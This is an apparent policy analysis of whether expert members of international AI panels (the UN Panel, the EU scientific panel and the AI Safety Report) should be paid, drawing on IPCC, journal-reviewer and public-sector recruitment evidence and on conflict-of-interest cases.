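The EU's scientific panel is the only one of these AI bodies whose published rules provide for paying experts for their time. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), members earn a fee only after being appointed to a task that the Commission's AI Office has requested, either as rapporteur, who leads the task, or as contributor, who assists.

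The Commission may appoint one rapporteur and two contributors for each task. The panel has 60 members, so the AI Office would have to request at least 20 tasks for every member to earn a fee. The Commission chooses the three partly for their expertise and availability, so some members will probably earn several fees and others none.

All members have work to do in the meantime. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) says members should attend meetings systematically, prepare for them and comment on documents, but does not give a number of days. According to the Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about AI models escaping human control. Under the regulation, members who attended could reclaim their travel costs but would not earn a fee for attendance alone.

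The regulation also provides no fee for the formal alerts about systemic risks that members prepare on their own initiative. A majority of the panel must agree to each alert, so at least 31 people have to consider the evidence when all 60 seats are filled. If the AI Office then decides to act, the Commission appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise on the measures, and they may receive a fee for that work.

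The regulation provides for "adequate remuneration" but sets no daily rate, referring instead to the Commission's general financial rules. An older scheme gives some idea of the possible scale. The European Commission (2009) paid members of its scientific committees in other fields €385 per meeting day. Rapporteurs received a further sum that depended on the complexity of the subject, the amount of literature and the time needed. At €385 a day, 220 working days would come to about €85,000 a year, a respectable academic wage at the time but less than many consultants charge.

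That scheme's design was also more generous, because it paid people to attend. The AI panel may not use the same rate, especially after 17 years of inflation.

National authorities can ask the panel for help with enforcing the AI Act, and their governments may have to pay fees for it. The original law, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 69* reproduces beside the new version, left the level and structure of these fees to a later regulation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) simplified this in July 2026 by requiring any fee for a member state to match what the Commission would pay for similar work. Experts therefore have no financial reason to prefer a member state's request to one from the Commission, but a small country with a tight budget may still hesitate to ask.

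The Commission reimburses travel, and subsistence where the secretariat considers it appropriate, only within the funds available that year. This limit is unlikely to affect a member who travels from Ghent, but it could matter to those who travel further. The panel includes nationals of Canada, Australia, Egypt and the United States.

### "Unpaid" usually means paid by someone else

IPCC authors and IPBES experts receive no fee. A university or public research institute usually supports them financially while they read, write and answer reviewers. Governments sometimes add to this, for example by paying for a chapter lead's research assistant.

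For an expert whose employer grants time off from other duties, the employer's contribution is easy to state:

employer's contribution = annual cost of employing the expert × share of working time released

IPBES fellows spend up to 15% of their working time on an assessment, or about 33 days of a 220-day working year. The UN has not said how many hours it expects from members of the UN Panel. If each of the 40 members gave 15%, together they would do the work of six full-time experts, and none of that work would appear in the UN's budget.

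Many kinds of employer indirectly pay for the experts' panel work. The United Nations says the UN Panel's members come from universities, companies, civil society, the technical community, governments and international organisations. Princeton pays Adji Bousso Dieng a salary, and Makerere University pays Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende one. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, so a company that sells AI employs one of the people who assess it. The EU panel's rules would exclude him because its members may not work for a provider of AI systems.

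Yoshua Bengio sits on both panels and chairs the Safety Report. He is also a professor at the Université de Montréal and co-president of LawZero, an AI safety organisation. Of his two panel seats and his role as chair, only the seat on the EU panel comes with a published right to a fee, and only if the Commission gives him a task.

Employers also benefit when their staff serve on panels. Princeton announced its two appointments, and a university can cite such work when it seeks students or grants. The Secretary-General wrote in 1976 that appointment to a UN body brought honour to a member's country and distinction to the member. It is reasonable to regard a panel seat as part of the job for a professor whose contract includes public service.

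The arrangement works much less well for people without such a contract. A freelance researcher who gives 33 days to a panel loses up to 33 days of income. Awa Bousso Dramé, the UN Panel's member from Cabo Verde, runs her own company, so her panel work presumably takes time away from her business.

A salary does not guarantee that an expert is paid for panel work either. A lecturer whose university gives her no time off for it must do it in her evenings and holidays, just as a freelancer must give up income. An author list that names every expert's university therefore shows who employs them, but not who is paying for the assessment.

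In the table, "employers" means employers that release some of the expert's time. Where they do not, the experts bear the cost themselves.

| Body | Pay for time | Costs covered | Who pays for the expert's time | Expected workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | None | Not stated in the open call, though gifts may cover travel | Employers or members themselves | Yearly report, briefs and meetings, with no hours given |
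| UN advisory body on AI, 2023–24 | Unclear, probably none | Unclear | Probably employers or members themselves | 12 months, part time |
| Safety Report: chair and writers | Unclear | Unclear | Probably employers, at least in part | Drafting and revising the report |
| Safety Report: advisers | Unclear | Unclear | Probably governments and other employers | Comments on drafts |
| Safety Report: staff | Salary | Part of the job | Mainly the British government | Regular employment |
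| EU scientific panel | Fee for rapporteurs and contributors on requested tasks | Travel, and sometimes subsistence | The Commission or a member state for those tasks, otherwise employers or members | Meetings, preparation and tasks, with no number of days |
| IPCC authors | None | Travel for those from developing countries and economies in transition | Employers, sometimes with government help | Part-time work over several years |
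| IPBES fellows | None | Selected meetings for those from developing countries and economies in transition | Employers | Up to 15% of working time |
| UN human rights rapporteurs | None | Official travel | Employers or rapporteurs themselves | Country visits and regular reports |
| Three UN treaty bodies and the International Law Commission | $1 a year | Travel and subsistence | Employers or members themselves | Sessions lasting weeks, plus preparation |
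| International Civil Service Commission, chair and vice-chair | $50,000 and $45,000 a year in 1976 | Official travel | The UN system | Full time |

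## Would pay help to recruit and keep the right experts?

An expert gives up little by doing unpaid panel work if her employer releases her for it. Otherwise she has to take the time from something else, such as paid consulting, a grant application or rest. The value of the best alternative she gives up is her opportunity cost. Supporters of pay argue that opportunity costs vary so much between experts that an unpaid post excludes people with little money or little control over their time, even though the offer looks the same to everyone.

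### Forty days a year for three experts

IPBES is the nearest guide to the UN Panel's workload. Under its *Second global assessment of biodiversity and ecosystem services* (2025), lead authors should give at least 15% of their working time, coordinating lead authors at least 20% and co-chairs at least 30%. In a 220-day working year, those minimums are 33, 44 and 66 days. So 40 days a year is a reasonable guess for a member of the UN Panel.

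An expert will serve unpaid if the work is worth at least as much to her as it costs her. If it isn't, the gap is the payment she needs:

payment needed = (days her employer does not release × value of a day) − value of serving

Experts who serve may gain reputation, contacts, the chance to work on a subject that interests them and the satisfaction of being useful. Suppose these benefits are worth $3,000 a year to each of three experts, who differ only in their costs. Suppose also that all three expected 25 days of work when they applied, but the work takes 40. The amounts are invented, but the differences between the experts are realistic.

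| Expert | Days released | Value of an unreleased day | Expected cost (25 days) | Actual cost (40 days) | Decision without pay | Payment needed for 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenured professor | All | Does not apply | $0 | $0 | Joins and stays | None |
| Lecturer with a heavy teaching load | None | $100 | $2,500 | $4,000 | Joins, then drops out | $1,000 |
| Independent researcher | None | $300 | $7,500 | $12,000 | Declines | $9,000 |

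The independent researcher never appears in the panel's records. The lecturer stops contributing, though a fee of $25 a day would have kept her, and the membership list still looks balanced because she is on it.

That figure is probably too low, because she can stop working without resigning, as IPCC authors can. If $2,000 of the $3,000 comes from having the title, she keeps that part when she stops, and only $1,000 comes from the drafting itself. She would then need $3,000 in pay to continue. Keeping an expert working can therefore cost more than getting her to accept the seat.

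If the lecturer already works every evening, she may turn down even the $3,000 because she has no time. But if her university can hire a replacement teacher for $80 a day, releasing her for all 40 days would cost $3,200, and she would have the time. Her case mostly supports paying for teaching cover. The independent researcher has no employer to release her, so only a fee would work.

The results depend heavily on the value of serving. If it were $5,000 instead of $3,000, the lecturer would stay without pay and the independent researcher would need $7,000. People who oppose pay tend to assume that experts value prestige and duty highly, while people who favour it tend to assume that experts value them less. Nobody seems to have measured how much the members of a scientific panel value them.

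### Workload and dropout at the IPCC

The best evidence on workload comes from the IPCC's physical science group. Connors, Pirani and colleagues (2023), in *IPCC Working Group I Sixth Assessment Report Authors’ Survey*, report that between the fourth and sixth assessments the number of climate publications and review comments grew by more than 500% and 260% respectively. Author teams grew by only 140%, and they shrank between the fifth assessment and the sixth. The authors who spoke to Carbon Brief called the work "intense", "stressful" and "unsustainable".

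Some of the burden comes from working in a large international team. For *The Reality of IPCC Authors in the 6th Assessment Cycle*, Day and Meadows (2026) interviewed authors from all the working groups, who said that combining a huge literature across scattered teams added to their time constraints. A fee would compensate them for their time but would not reduce the hours the work takes.

Author dropout is well known at the IPCC but poorly measured. Hughes attributes dropout among developing-country authors to the time commitment. Connors and colleagues add that when an author stops contributing, the rest of the team takes on more work. This leaves the remaining authors less time for their other work, and those with the least spare time are presumably the most likely to leave next.

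Connors and colleagues say they can only speculate about why authors leave, because people who have stopped contributing probably don't answer surveys either. Their response rates support this. In early 2022 they surveyed all 234 authors and review editors, and 152 (65%) replied. Africans made up 9% of the people surveyed but only 3% of those who replied, so only four or five of about 21 Africans answered. By the same calculation, about three quarters of Europeans did.

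The survey is least informative about the people a payment scheme would mainly be for. African authors who did not answer it had not necessarily dropped out of the assessment, since they might have had a bad connection or been tired of forms. The pandemic also disrupted this assessment more than most.

The authors who replied wanted more contributing authors and chapter scientists, better software for handling review comments, and earlier training. None of the survey's key messages mentions a fee. This is some evidence that experts who stay to the end would prefer practical help over pay, though we would expect that from people who could afford to stay.

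The IPCC's volunteer chapter scientists stayed on more often than the paid ones, but the group was too small to show that pay does not improve retention.

For the UN Panel, Morse and colleagues expected that experts would have full-time jobs elsewhere and that the workload might lead some to leave after a short period. They suggested giving some experts specific roles, partly so that candidates would know in advance how much time the work needed. Telling candidates this costs little and reduces dropout, but it does not broaden the membership. In the example above, the lecturer would have declined at once if she had known that the work would take 40 days. The panel could then have given her seat to someone with more time, but that person would probably have been more like the professor.

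### What do 2,600 applications show?

The strongest evidence in favor of unpaid service is that about 65 people applied for each unpaid seat on the UN Panel. The IPCC has no trouble filling its author teams either. Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work on Key Global Climate Reports* reports that American scientists are still working on the current assessment even though their government has withdrawn its support. A fee may therefore seem a waste of money.

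The applications show that plenty of people are willing to serve, but they are much weaker evidence that the people selected can give the time. Applying took a few hours and had a small chance of success, so candidates had little reason to work out beforehand who would cover their teaching. The UN's published criteria do not include an employer's agreement to release the candidate. Selecting for outstanding expertise may even favour people who are already overcommitted.

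The total also leaves out everyone who never applied. Some of them presumably decided against it because the post was unpaid, and others may not have heard of it. Nabil (2025) reports anecdotal evidence in *How the UN Can Play a Constructive but Limited Role in AI* that many scientists at leading universities did not know about the call for the UN's earlier advisory body on AI. If the same happened in 2025, better advertising would help more than paying experts. Applicants came from over 140 countries, so up to about 50 UN member states had no applicants. Many of those states may have few AI researchers.

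The best applicants may turn down a job even when many people apply. In 2011 the economists Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi ran an experiment on pay while the Mexican government was recruiting 350 community development agents for poor and often violent municipalities. According to *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, from J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, they randomly chose 65 of 106 recruitment sites to advertise a monthly wage of 5,000 pesos (about $500), while the other 41 advertised 3,750 pesos.

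In the recruitment drive studied in *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2012), more than 2,250 people applied, over six for every post. But only 43% of people offered a job at the lower wage accepted it, compared with 58% at the higher wage. At the lower wage, each extra ten kilometres between home and work cut acceptance by 2.7 percentage points, while at the higher wage distance made almost no difference. The paper estimated that a 1% higher wage increased the supply of workers by about 2%.

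A UN Panel seat is part-time and carries far more prestige than those jobs, so fewer people will turn it down. The comparison hardly applies to the professor, but it is more useful for the independent researcher, who has to weigh the seat against other paid work much as the Mexican applicants did. The finding about distance also suggests that pay would matter most to panel members who find it hardest to take part because they face long journeys, visa applications and poor connections.

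### Does money attract the wrong people?

A common worry is that pay changes who applies, attracting people who want the money and putting off those who want to serve. A fee could also weaken the motivation of existing members, an effect economists call crowding out, because they start to see a public duty as a job, and perhaps a badly paid one. The two worries need different tests, since a panel might be able to screen out the wrong applicants but could not easily restore a member's lost sense of duty.

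In Mexico, the higher wage attracted applicants who scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on an IQ test, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to about the 58th percentile. They also scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of motivation for public service. That second difference is small, but critics of pay would predict the opposite. The experiment did not measure how well the recruits then did their jobs, and all the applicants may have overstated their motivation because they filled in the questionnaire while applying for a job.

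In Uganda, higher advertised pay seemed to attract less committed people. BRAC, a large development organisation, was recruiting women as part-time health promoters to visit households, give health advice and sell products such as soap for a small profit. The economist Erika Deserranno arranged for different villages to see different leaflets. J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda* reports that one leaflet promised at least 7,000 Ugandan shillings a month (about $2), another up to 30,000, and a third up to 200,000 (about $59).

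The highest earnings figure on the leaflet drew about three applicants per vacancy, compared with two for the lowest. But women who had volunteered in health before were less likely to apply when they saw the highest figure. After two years, recruits from the high-pay villages were 14 percentage points more likely to have quit, and they had carried out fewer pre- and postnatal checks. Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, explains that candidates took high earnings as a sign that the job did less good for the community, so those who cared most about the community stayed away.

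Disappointment could also explain the quitting. The leaflets described the same job, and most women who had read "up to 200,000" were never going to earn that much. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) cites Deserranno's result and describes the people who quit more often as those who had earned less than they expected. If that is right, part of the lesson is to avoid exaggerating the pay.

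Ashraf and colleagues ran an experiment in Zambia, where the government was hiring two community health workers for each of 167 rural communities. They varied the career prospects they advertised, not the pay. Recruitment posters stressed promotion to jobs such as nurse or clinical officer in half of the 48 districts, and serving the community in the other half. Everyone hired then got the same year of training and the same information about careers, so any later difference in performance between the two groups came from who had applied and been chosen.

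As critics would expect, the career posters drew applicants who were on average more able and less concerned with helping others. But among the most able applicants, those who had seen the career posters cared just as much about helping others as those who had not, and the selection panels mostly hired from this most able group. Workers recruited with the career posters made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, the share of young children who were underweight fell by 25%.

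Ashraf and colleagues explain the result with a simple model. A person applies if

chance of selection × value of the job − cost of applying > value of the best alternative

Able people have better alternatives, so a very able person who still applies for a modest job must get something else out of it, probably the satisfaction of helping. A body can therefore raise the material rewards without losing much public spirit among the people it hires, provided it chooses only the most able applicants rather than picking at random.

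This may help to explain why the Zambian and Ugandan results differ. In Uganda, the BRAC officers had two or three candidates per vacancy and little room to choose. The UN had about 65 candidates per seat, so its situation is much closer to Zambia's, as long as its selectors can recognise ability. In regions with only a few qualified applicants, its situation would be closer to Uganda's.

None of these experiments involved people with international reputations, and their subjects were competing for jobs that could change their families' standard of living. Experts who apply to the UN also know more about scientific panels than a Ugandan villager could learn from a leaflet, so they should infer less from a fee about the work's purpose. They might correctly infer that the work is demanding, since J-PAL mentions earlier research suggesting that higher pay gives this impression.

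The UN could test this when it recruits for the term that starts in 2029. It could mention financial support in the announcements it sends to a random half of countries, but offer the same support to everyone it appoints, much as the Zambian experiment gave all recruits the same conditions after hiring. Some governments would probably object to receiving announcements that left out the support.

### Would a small fee be worse than none?

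The best-known evidence that pay can weaken the motivation of people already doing the work comes from very small payments. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini gave Israeli students a 50-question IQ test. Students who were paid nothing per correct answer got about 28 right on average, those paid a tenth of a shekel (a few US cents) got about 23, and those paid one shekel or more got about 34.

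The result is a reason to be wary of token honoraria, although an IQ test in a laboratory is a poor model for three years on a UN panel, where members have reputations to protect and colleagues notice when a chapter is late. A fee of $500 for 40 days comes to $12.50 a day. A professor in Zurich might find that slightly insulting, and so might a lecturer who earns $100 a day, although the $500 would equal five days of her pay. It is difficult to choose one fee for everybody because the same sum can be a token to one member and useful income to another.

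The old UN payment of a dollar a year probably does no harm of this kind, because it is too small for anyone to see it as the price of the work.

### Experiments with paid reviewers

Among the kinds of work where the effect of pay has been tested, reviewing papers for journals is the most similar to panel work. Like panel experts, reviewers are researchers with other jobs who judge evidence, usually without pay. The main difference is that a review takes hours or days, while panel work takes weeks every year.

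In an experiment published in 2014, Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and László Sándor studied 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* and offered some of them $100 for meeting a four-week deadline. The offer cut the median review time by eight days, according to the summary of earlier work in *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, by Cotton, Alam and colleagues. When the payments ended, the referees who had received them were no slower than those who had faced the same deadline without money, so this direct test found no crowding out. Tenured professors responded less than other referees to cash and more to being told that the journal would publish their review times.

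Cotton and colleagues tried larger payments at *Critical Care Medicine*. From September 2023 to March 2024, the journal alternated every two weeks between offering $250 for a review and offering nothing.

| | No offer | $250 offer |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations | 301 | 414 |
| Accepted | 144 (48%) | 218 (53%) |
| Completed | 127 (42%) | 206 (50%) |
| Accepted but never completed | 17 (12% of those who accepted) | 12 (6% of those who accepted) |
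| Median quality score out of 100 | 75 | 75 |

The difference in acceptances could easily be due to chance, but the difference in completed reviews was statistically significant. The last comparison, among people who accepted, needs some caution because it covers only 29 reviewers, but it suggests that pay did at least as much to get people to finish as to get them to agree. Getting people to finish would be the more useful effect for a body whose members readily accept and then stop contributing. The quality scores showed no sign that paid reviewers cared less about the work.

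Paying reviewers was also an expensive way to get more reviews. At the unpaid rate, 414 invitations would have produced about 175 reviews. The journal got 206 and paid $250 for each, a total of $51,500, or more than $1,600 for each extra review. Most of the money went to people who would have done the work anyway. A flat fee for panel members would have the same problem, because it would also go to professors whose universities already give them time for the work.

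The journal *Biology Open* has reported much larger effects. *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (2025), from EASE, an association of science editors, describes the journal's first pilot, which covered 20 manuscripts in the second half of 2024. Some reviewers earned £220 for each manuscript. Others received a retainer of £600 a quarter and had to review every manuscript the journal sent them, up to three. All reviewers had four working days to finish a review. The retainer is the closer model for a panel, because it pays experts for being available as well as for finished work.

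*Biology Open* extended paid reviewing in 2025, at £220 per manuscript. According to Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days*, reviewers accepted 67% of paid invitations and 23% of ordinary ones. Of those who accepted, 98% of paid reviewers and 87% of unpaid reviewers finished their reviews. The average time to a first decision fell from 37.7 working days to 5.5.

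These gains are too large to credit to the money alone. The journal did not assign reviewers at random, and the paid ones had signed up in advance for fast work, so they were already more willing than strangers invited by email. The journal also paid them only if they met the deadline and an editor judged the review good enough. A panel could likewise pay experts only for finished drafts, but someone would then have to judge whether the drafts were good enough, including those by the most eminent experts.

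The reviewing experiments suggest that modest fees for short tasks are unlikely to cause serious crowding out among academics. They cannot show whether a fee would keep a lecturer drafting in the third year of her term. An extra $250 can persuade her to work on a Saturday, but she usually also needs her head of department's agreement to give up 40 working days.

### Salaries in the AI industry

Climate panels rarely compete with employers who pay as much as AI companies do. Suppose a senior researcher at a leading company earns $1 million a year. Over 220 working days, that is about $4,500 a day, so matching it for 40 days would cost about $182,000. The UN has never paid an honorarium close to that for part-time work, and governments would be unlikely to approve one.

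A panel may not need to match it. A company may release such a researcher on full pay. Like the tenured professor, she would then need no fee, though being paid by the company raises questions about her independence. If she has to use her own time, someone with her income can usually afford to work unpaid, and by the reasoning of Ashraf and colleagues she would apply only if she cared a good deal about the work. A fee of a few thousand dollars is unlikely to change her decision.

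Industry pay probably matters more for experts further down the income scale. If a lecturer in Nairobi can test models remotely for a foreign company at $300 a day, she gives up $300 for each day of panel work instead of $100. Her costs are then the same as the independent researcher's, and the payment she needs for 40 days rises from $1,000 to $9,000. As AI companies hire more people in developing countries, the experts the UN Panel finds hardest to replace will become more expensive to keep, even if their university salaries stay the same.

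## Would pay make experts more or less independent?

A company that keeps a researcher on full pay while she serves on an expert body saves the body a fee, but it is then paying one of the people who assess its products. An expert is independent here if she would reach the same conclusions whoever paid her, which nobody can observe directly. People arguing about pay often confuse its effect on what experts write with its effect on what readers believe about them.

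### Two arguments against a fee

The simpler argument concerns what experts write:

1. Whoever pays panel members can stop paying them.
2. People avoid displeasing someone who can cut their income.
3. So paid members will lean towards the conclusions the payer wants.

The first premise depends on the terms of payment. A payer who has committed a fixed sum for three years cannot withdraw it over a chapter they dislike. The EU's scientific panel is more exposed to pressure, because it pays only the experts whom the Commission picks for each task. An expert who wants another task has a reason to please the AI Office.

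The second premise is plausible, but how strongly it applies depends on how much the money matters to the recipient. A flat fee of $4,000 a year would add 18% to the salary of a lecturer who earns $100 a day, or $22,000 over a 220-day working year, but only 2% to the salary of a professor who earns $200,000. A flat fee therefore creates the most dependence among the members it is meant to help, which is awkward for supporters of pay.

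The conclusion also holds only if the payer wants something. Oweke describes UN bodies competing for mandates on AI as donor money shrinks, and sometimes lobbying governments to strengthen their own mandates. An office in that position might welcome a finding that AI needs more international coordination. But it has much less at stake than a company does when experts discuss whether the company's model is dangerous. Unpaid members also have a reason to please the UN if they enjoy the title and hope for a second term.

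The other argument is about what readers believe:

1. People who dislike an assessment look for reasons to dismiss it.
2. A fee is an easy reason to explain, whether or not it affected the text.
3. So paying authors makes an assessment easier to dismiss.

The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, written for a network of science academies, warns that allegations of conflict or bias can undermine a report no matter how competent its panel was.

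The IPCC's defenders have used the second premise. When opponents of climate policy say that scientists exaggerate warming for money, defenders often reply that IPCC authors are volunteers. That is a good reply to the charge that the IPCC pays authors for their findings, but it doesn't address the charge that someone else pays them.

### The IPCC's volunteers and the oil industry

In September 2026 an international team of journalists published an investigation of the 223 lead authors in the IPCC's working group on mitigation. Haas and Denker, in *Lobby-Skandal beim Weltklimarat?*, reported for German television that 29 of the 223 (13%) had contacts with the oil and gas industry. According to the National Herald's *IPCC authors linked to Saudi Aramco, fossil fuel interests*, the Guardian, which took part in the investigation, counted 20 cases of strong concern, 11 of which involved authors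 linked to Saudi Arabia.

Some IPCC authors work for the oil company Saudi Aramco, while others have done joint research with it or work at institutes that cooperate with it. One lead author of the chapter on energy systems has worked for Aramco since 2022, but the IPCC lists him under Imperial College London, where he holds an honorary post.

Haas and Denker mention these ties alongside the IPCC's 2023 support for carbon capture, which could let oil producers keep selling oil for longer. The link is weak because the 223 authors are writing the next assessment. Some may have worked on the last one too, but a list of current authors can't explain an earlier team's conclusions.

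The IPCC replied that a professional affiliation is not in itself a conflict of interest and that no single author, institution or country determines a report's conclusions. It said the working group's bureau had resolved every potential conflict that authors reported and had not needed to refer anyone to the IPCC's conflict of interest committee. That may explain why the committee reported in March 2026 that it had found no conflicts among the authors.

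The reply doesn't make clear what the IPCC would count as a conflict of interest. If a job at an oil company doesn't count for an author assessing how to cut emissions from energy, it is hard to think of a job that would. Kevin Elliott, who studies research ethics at Michigan State University, thought the IPCC's existing policy covered the energy author's case.

Authors in unpaid posts can also accept money for other things. Bosmann-Delzon reports in *En el IPCC, el regalo envenenado del petróleo malasio para una copresidenta* that in 2024, a year after her election, a co-chair of the same working group received a prize from a Malaysian trust founded by Shell, Petronas and ExxonMobil. The prize was for her climate research and for promoting international cooperation, and she may well have deserved it. Earlier winners got 500,000 ringgit, about €109,000, but the trust would not reveal the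 size of her award. If she received the same sum, it was more than 25 times the $4,000 fee in the example above, and a ban on fees for IPCC work would not have covered it.

The fact that IPCC authors are volunteers was no defence against any of this, because nobody had accused the IPCC of paying them.

### Does a fee free an expert from her employer?

Supporters of pay start from the same facts and argue in the other direction:

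1. Experts need an income.
2. If a panel pays them nothing, all of it comes from employers, clients and funders.
3. Some of those have a much larger stake in the findings than the panel does.
4. So paying members makes them more independent.

The first three statements are hard to dispute, but the fourth doesn't follow from them, because a fee adds to an expert's salary without replacing it. If a company pays a researcher $1 million a year and a panel pays her $4,000, the company still provides 99.6% of her earnings, and she has as much reason as before to avoid embarrassing it.

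Pay makes an expert more independent only if it replaces their other income, as it did for the full-time chair and vice-chair of the International Civil Service Commission. A buyout makes the expert only partly independent of their employer, because they return to the same employer afterwards and will want to be welcome there.

Pay can also change who serves. An unpaid post suits people whose employers will release them, and a company has an especially strong reason to release someone to a panel that assesses its products. A fee allows independent researchers to accept when they would otherwise decline. A smaller share of the members then have an employer with a stake in the result, although no individual member has become more independent. This works only if the selectors choose such researchers, and a small fee is unlikely to attract many of them.

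The argument that pay makes experts more independent is stronger for the membership as a whole than for any individual member. It is also easier to test at that level, because anyone can count how many members work for interested employers before and after a body starts paying its experts.

### Unpaid rapporteurs and their donors

The UN's human rights rapporteurs are unpaid and lack a budget. Many want more research help than the UN provides, so they have found outside donors to pay for it.

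In a database launched in October, UN Watch (2026) values this outside support at about $88 million, including estimates for in-kind help. The group compared rapporteurs' annual disclosures with American tax filings and grant records. It says that the disclosures omitted $11.8 million, which would be 13% of the total, and that rapporteurs declared another $1.4 million without naming the donors.

UN Watch is an advocacy group in Geneva, best known for defending Israel against criticism at the UN, and it openly dislikes many rapporteurs. Its announcement calls one of them "pro-Hamas" and complains about "progressive foundations". A Conservative politician chaired the launch in the British Parliament. The group's choice of cases and its broadest totals therefore need caution. This applies especially to the $42 million it flags for missing information, opaque sources or breaches of disclosure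 rules, because these faults differ greatly in seriousness.

Individual entries are easier to check. For 2022, the rapporteur on freedom of assembly declared $120,000 from the Ford Foundation, while Ford's tax records show a grant of $500,000 to a Geneva institute for his mandate. The difference could have an innocent explanation, such as a grant that covered several years. A UN requirement that donors and rapporteurs report the same figures would remove this uncertainty.

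Governments give money as well. UN Watch's *Ben Saul Attempts to Whitewash $150,000 from China* criticises a Chinese contribution in 2024 to the mandate on human rights and counter-terrorism. Saul, who holds that mandate, replied that the gift was not unusual and that Spain and Switzerland also contributed. The UN human rights office says that it receives such contributions itself and that donors have no say in appointments, priorities or findings. This helps protect experts from donor influence, but China could still choose which mandate to support. A donor can therefore affect which subjects get more staff without trying to change any findings.

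Much of the outside money in the database went through universities and charities to support the rapporteurs' work. A modest fee, such as $4,000, would not have replaced that money because it does not cover a researcher's salary. If a panel wants its members to avoid outside donors, paying for their assistants may matter more than paying the members themselves.

### Industry ties on the UN Panel

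When governments negotiated the UN Panel's terms, they disagreed about how much influence they should have but widely agreed that experts should be independent of large technology companies. Oweke doubts this is achievable, because four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. He adds that some of those companies have been accused of suppressing their employees' unfavourable research.

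Oweke does not name the four. Judging by the United Nations list of members, they are Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese, chief scientist at Salesforce and a professor at Stanford. About seven others work for or co-founded other businesses. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops AI, and Román Orús co-founded Multiverse Computing, a quantum and AI company. Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud but now directs a research laboratory.

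Four members out of 40 cannot outvote the rest. They could still have a good deal of influence over a passage if they draft it and few colleagues know the subject well enough to object. The limit of two members per affiliation stops any one company from dominating, but the UN General Assembly set no limit on members from the industry as a whole.

Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI must disclose their interests, but the Assembly did not require anyone to publish the declarations. The Panel cites the disclosures in its FAQ as a safeguard of impartiality, but does not explain what happens when a member discloses something serious.

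In July 2026 Tucker and colleagues criticised the absence of public declarations but said they did not doubt the members' integrity. They compared three other bodies' practices. The European Medicines Agency puts individual experts' declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps declarations confidential and has a committee review them. The IPCC's approach looks the least persuasive of the three after the investigation of its authors, because outsiders had to find the ties themselves and then take the IPCC's word that they were harmless.

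Secrecy also makes it hard to interpret what members say in public. On 21 September a reporter asked some of them about a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI could kill everyone. Barral, a Google executive, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Her remark reveals very little about whether her job leads her to play down the dangers of Google's products, because Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, who do not work for a technology company, also asked for a calmer discussion at the same event.

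### The Byline Times allegation

Four days later the British outlet Byline Times accused the UN Panel of a less direct conflict. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleges that the supposedly independent panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed, naming OpenAI and Anthropic. He also reports that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. No other outlet seems to have independently confirmed that acknowledgement.

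How much a tie to a company's funder matters depends partly on the funder's own interests. An investor who owns shares in Anthropic gains if governments regulate the company lightly. A foundation that once gave OpenAI a grant but owns no part of it has no such financial interest, though it may care about its reputation. It also matters whether the funder pays a UN Panel member's salary, supports her university or contributes to the Panel as a whole.

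"Conflict" is just as imprecise. The UN might use the word for an interest that a member declared and officials considered manageable, or for one that should have kept her out of a discussion, which would call for a very different response. Publishing the declarations and any UN decisions about them would let readers tell which kind Ahmed found.

Even if every tie he alleges exists, the case is weak evidence against paying members, because the alleged ties are to outside donors. A UN fee would not have created those ties, and it could have removed them only if it were large enough to replace the donors' money.

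### Do financial ties change experts' judgement?

American drug regulation provides some of the best data, because experts there vote in public on individual products. In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), the health economist Genevieve Pham-Kanter linked the declared interests of 1,379 committee members to 15,739 votes at 379 Food and Drug Administration (FDA) meetings between 1997 and 2011.

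Members with a financial tie only to the company whose drug was under review had 49% higher odds of voting in its favour than members with no ties. If a member with no ties had a 50% chance of voting for the company, a member with such a tie would have a chance of about 60%. Members who sat on an advisory board only for that company had almost five times the odds, which would mean a chance of about 83%.

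Members with ties to both the company and its competitors were not significantly more likely to support the company. Their opposing interests may cancel out, or companies may compete to hire experts whom everyone regards as fair.

The study cannot prove that money changed anyone's vote, because companies may pay doctors who already like their drugs. The FDA had kept out some people with serious conflicts, so stronger ties could have a larger effect than the study measured.

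A few biased votes also don't necessarily change a result. Peter Lurie, Cristina Almeida and colleagues examined 221 FDA meetings for a 2006 paper and found that removing the members with conflicts of interest would often have weakened support for a drug, but would not have changed the majority's verdict at any meeting. This is less reassuring for the UN Panel, because its members write a text together and one person can soften a paragraph without winning a vote.

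An experiment on forensic experts comes closer to showing cause and effect. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how dangerous certain offenders were. The experts all worked from the same files, but some believed the prosecution had hired them and others believed the defence had. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, enough to move a score from the middle of a group to about the 80th percentile.

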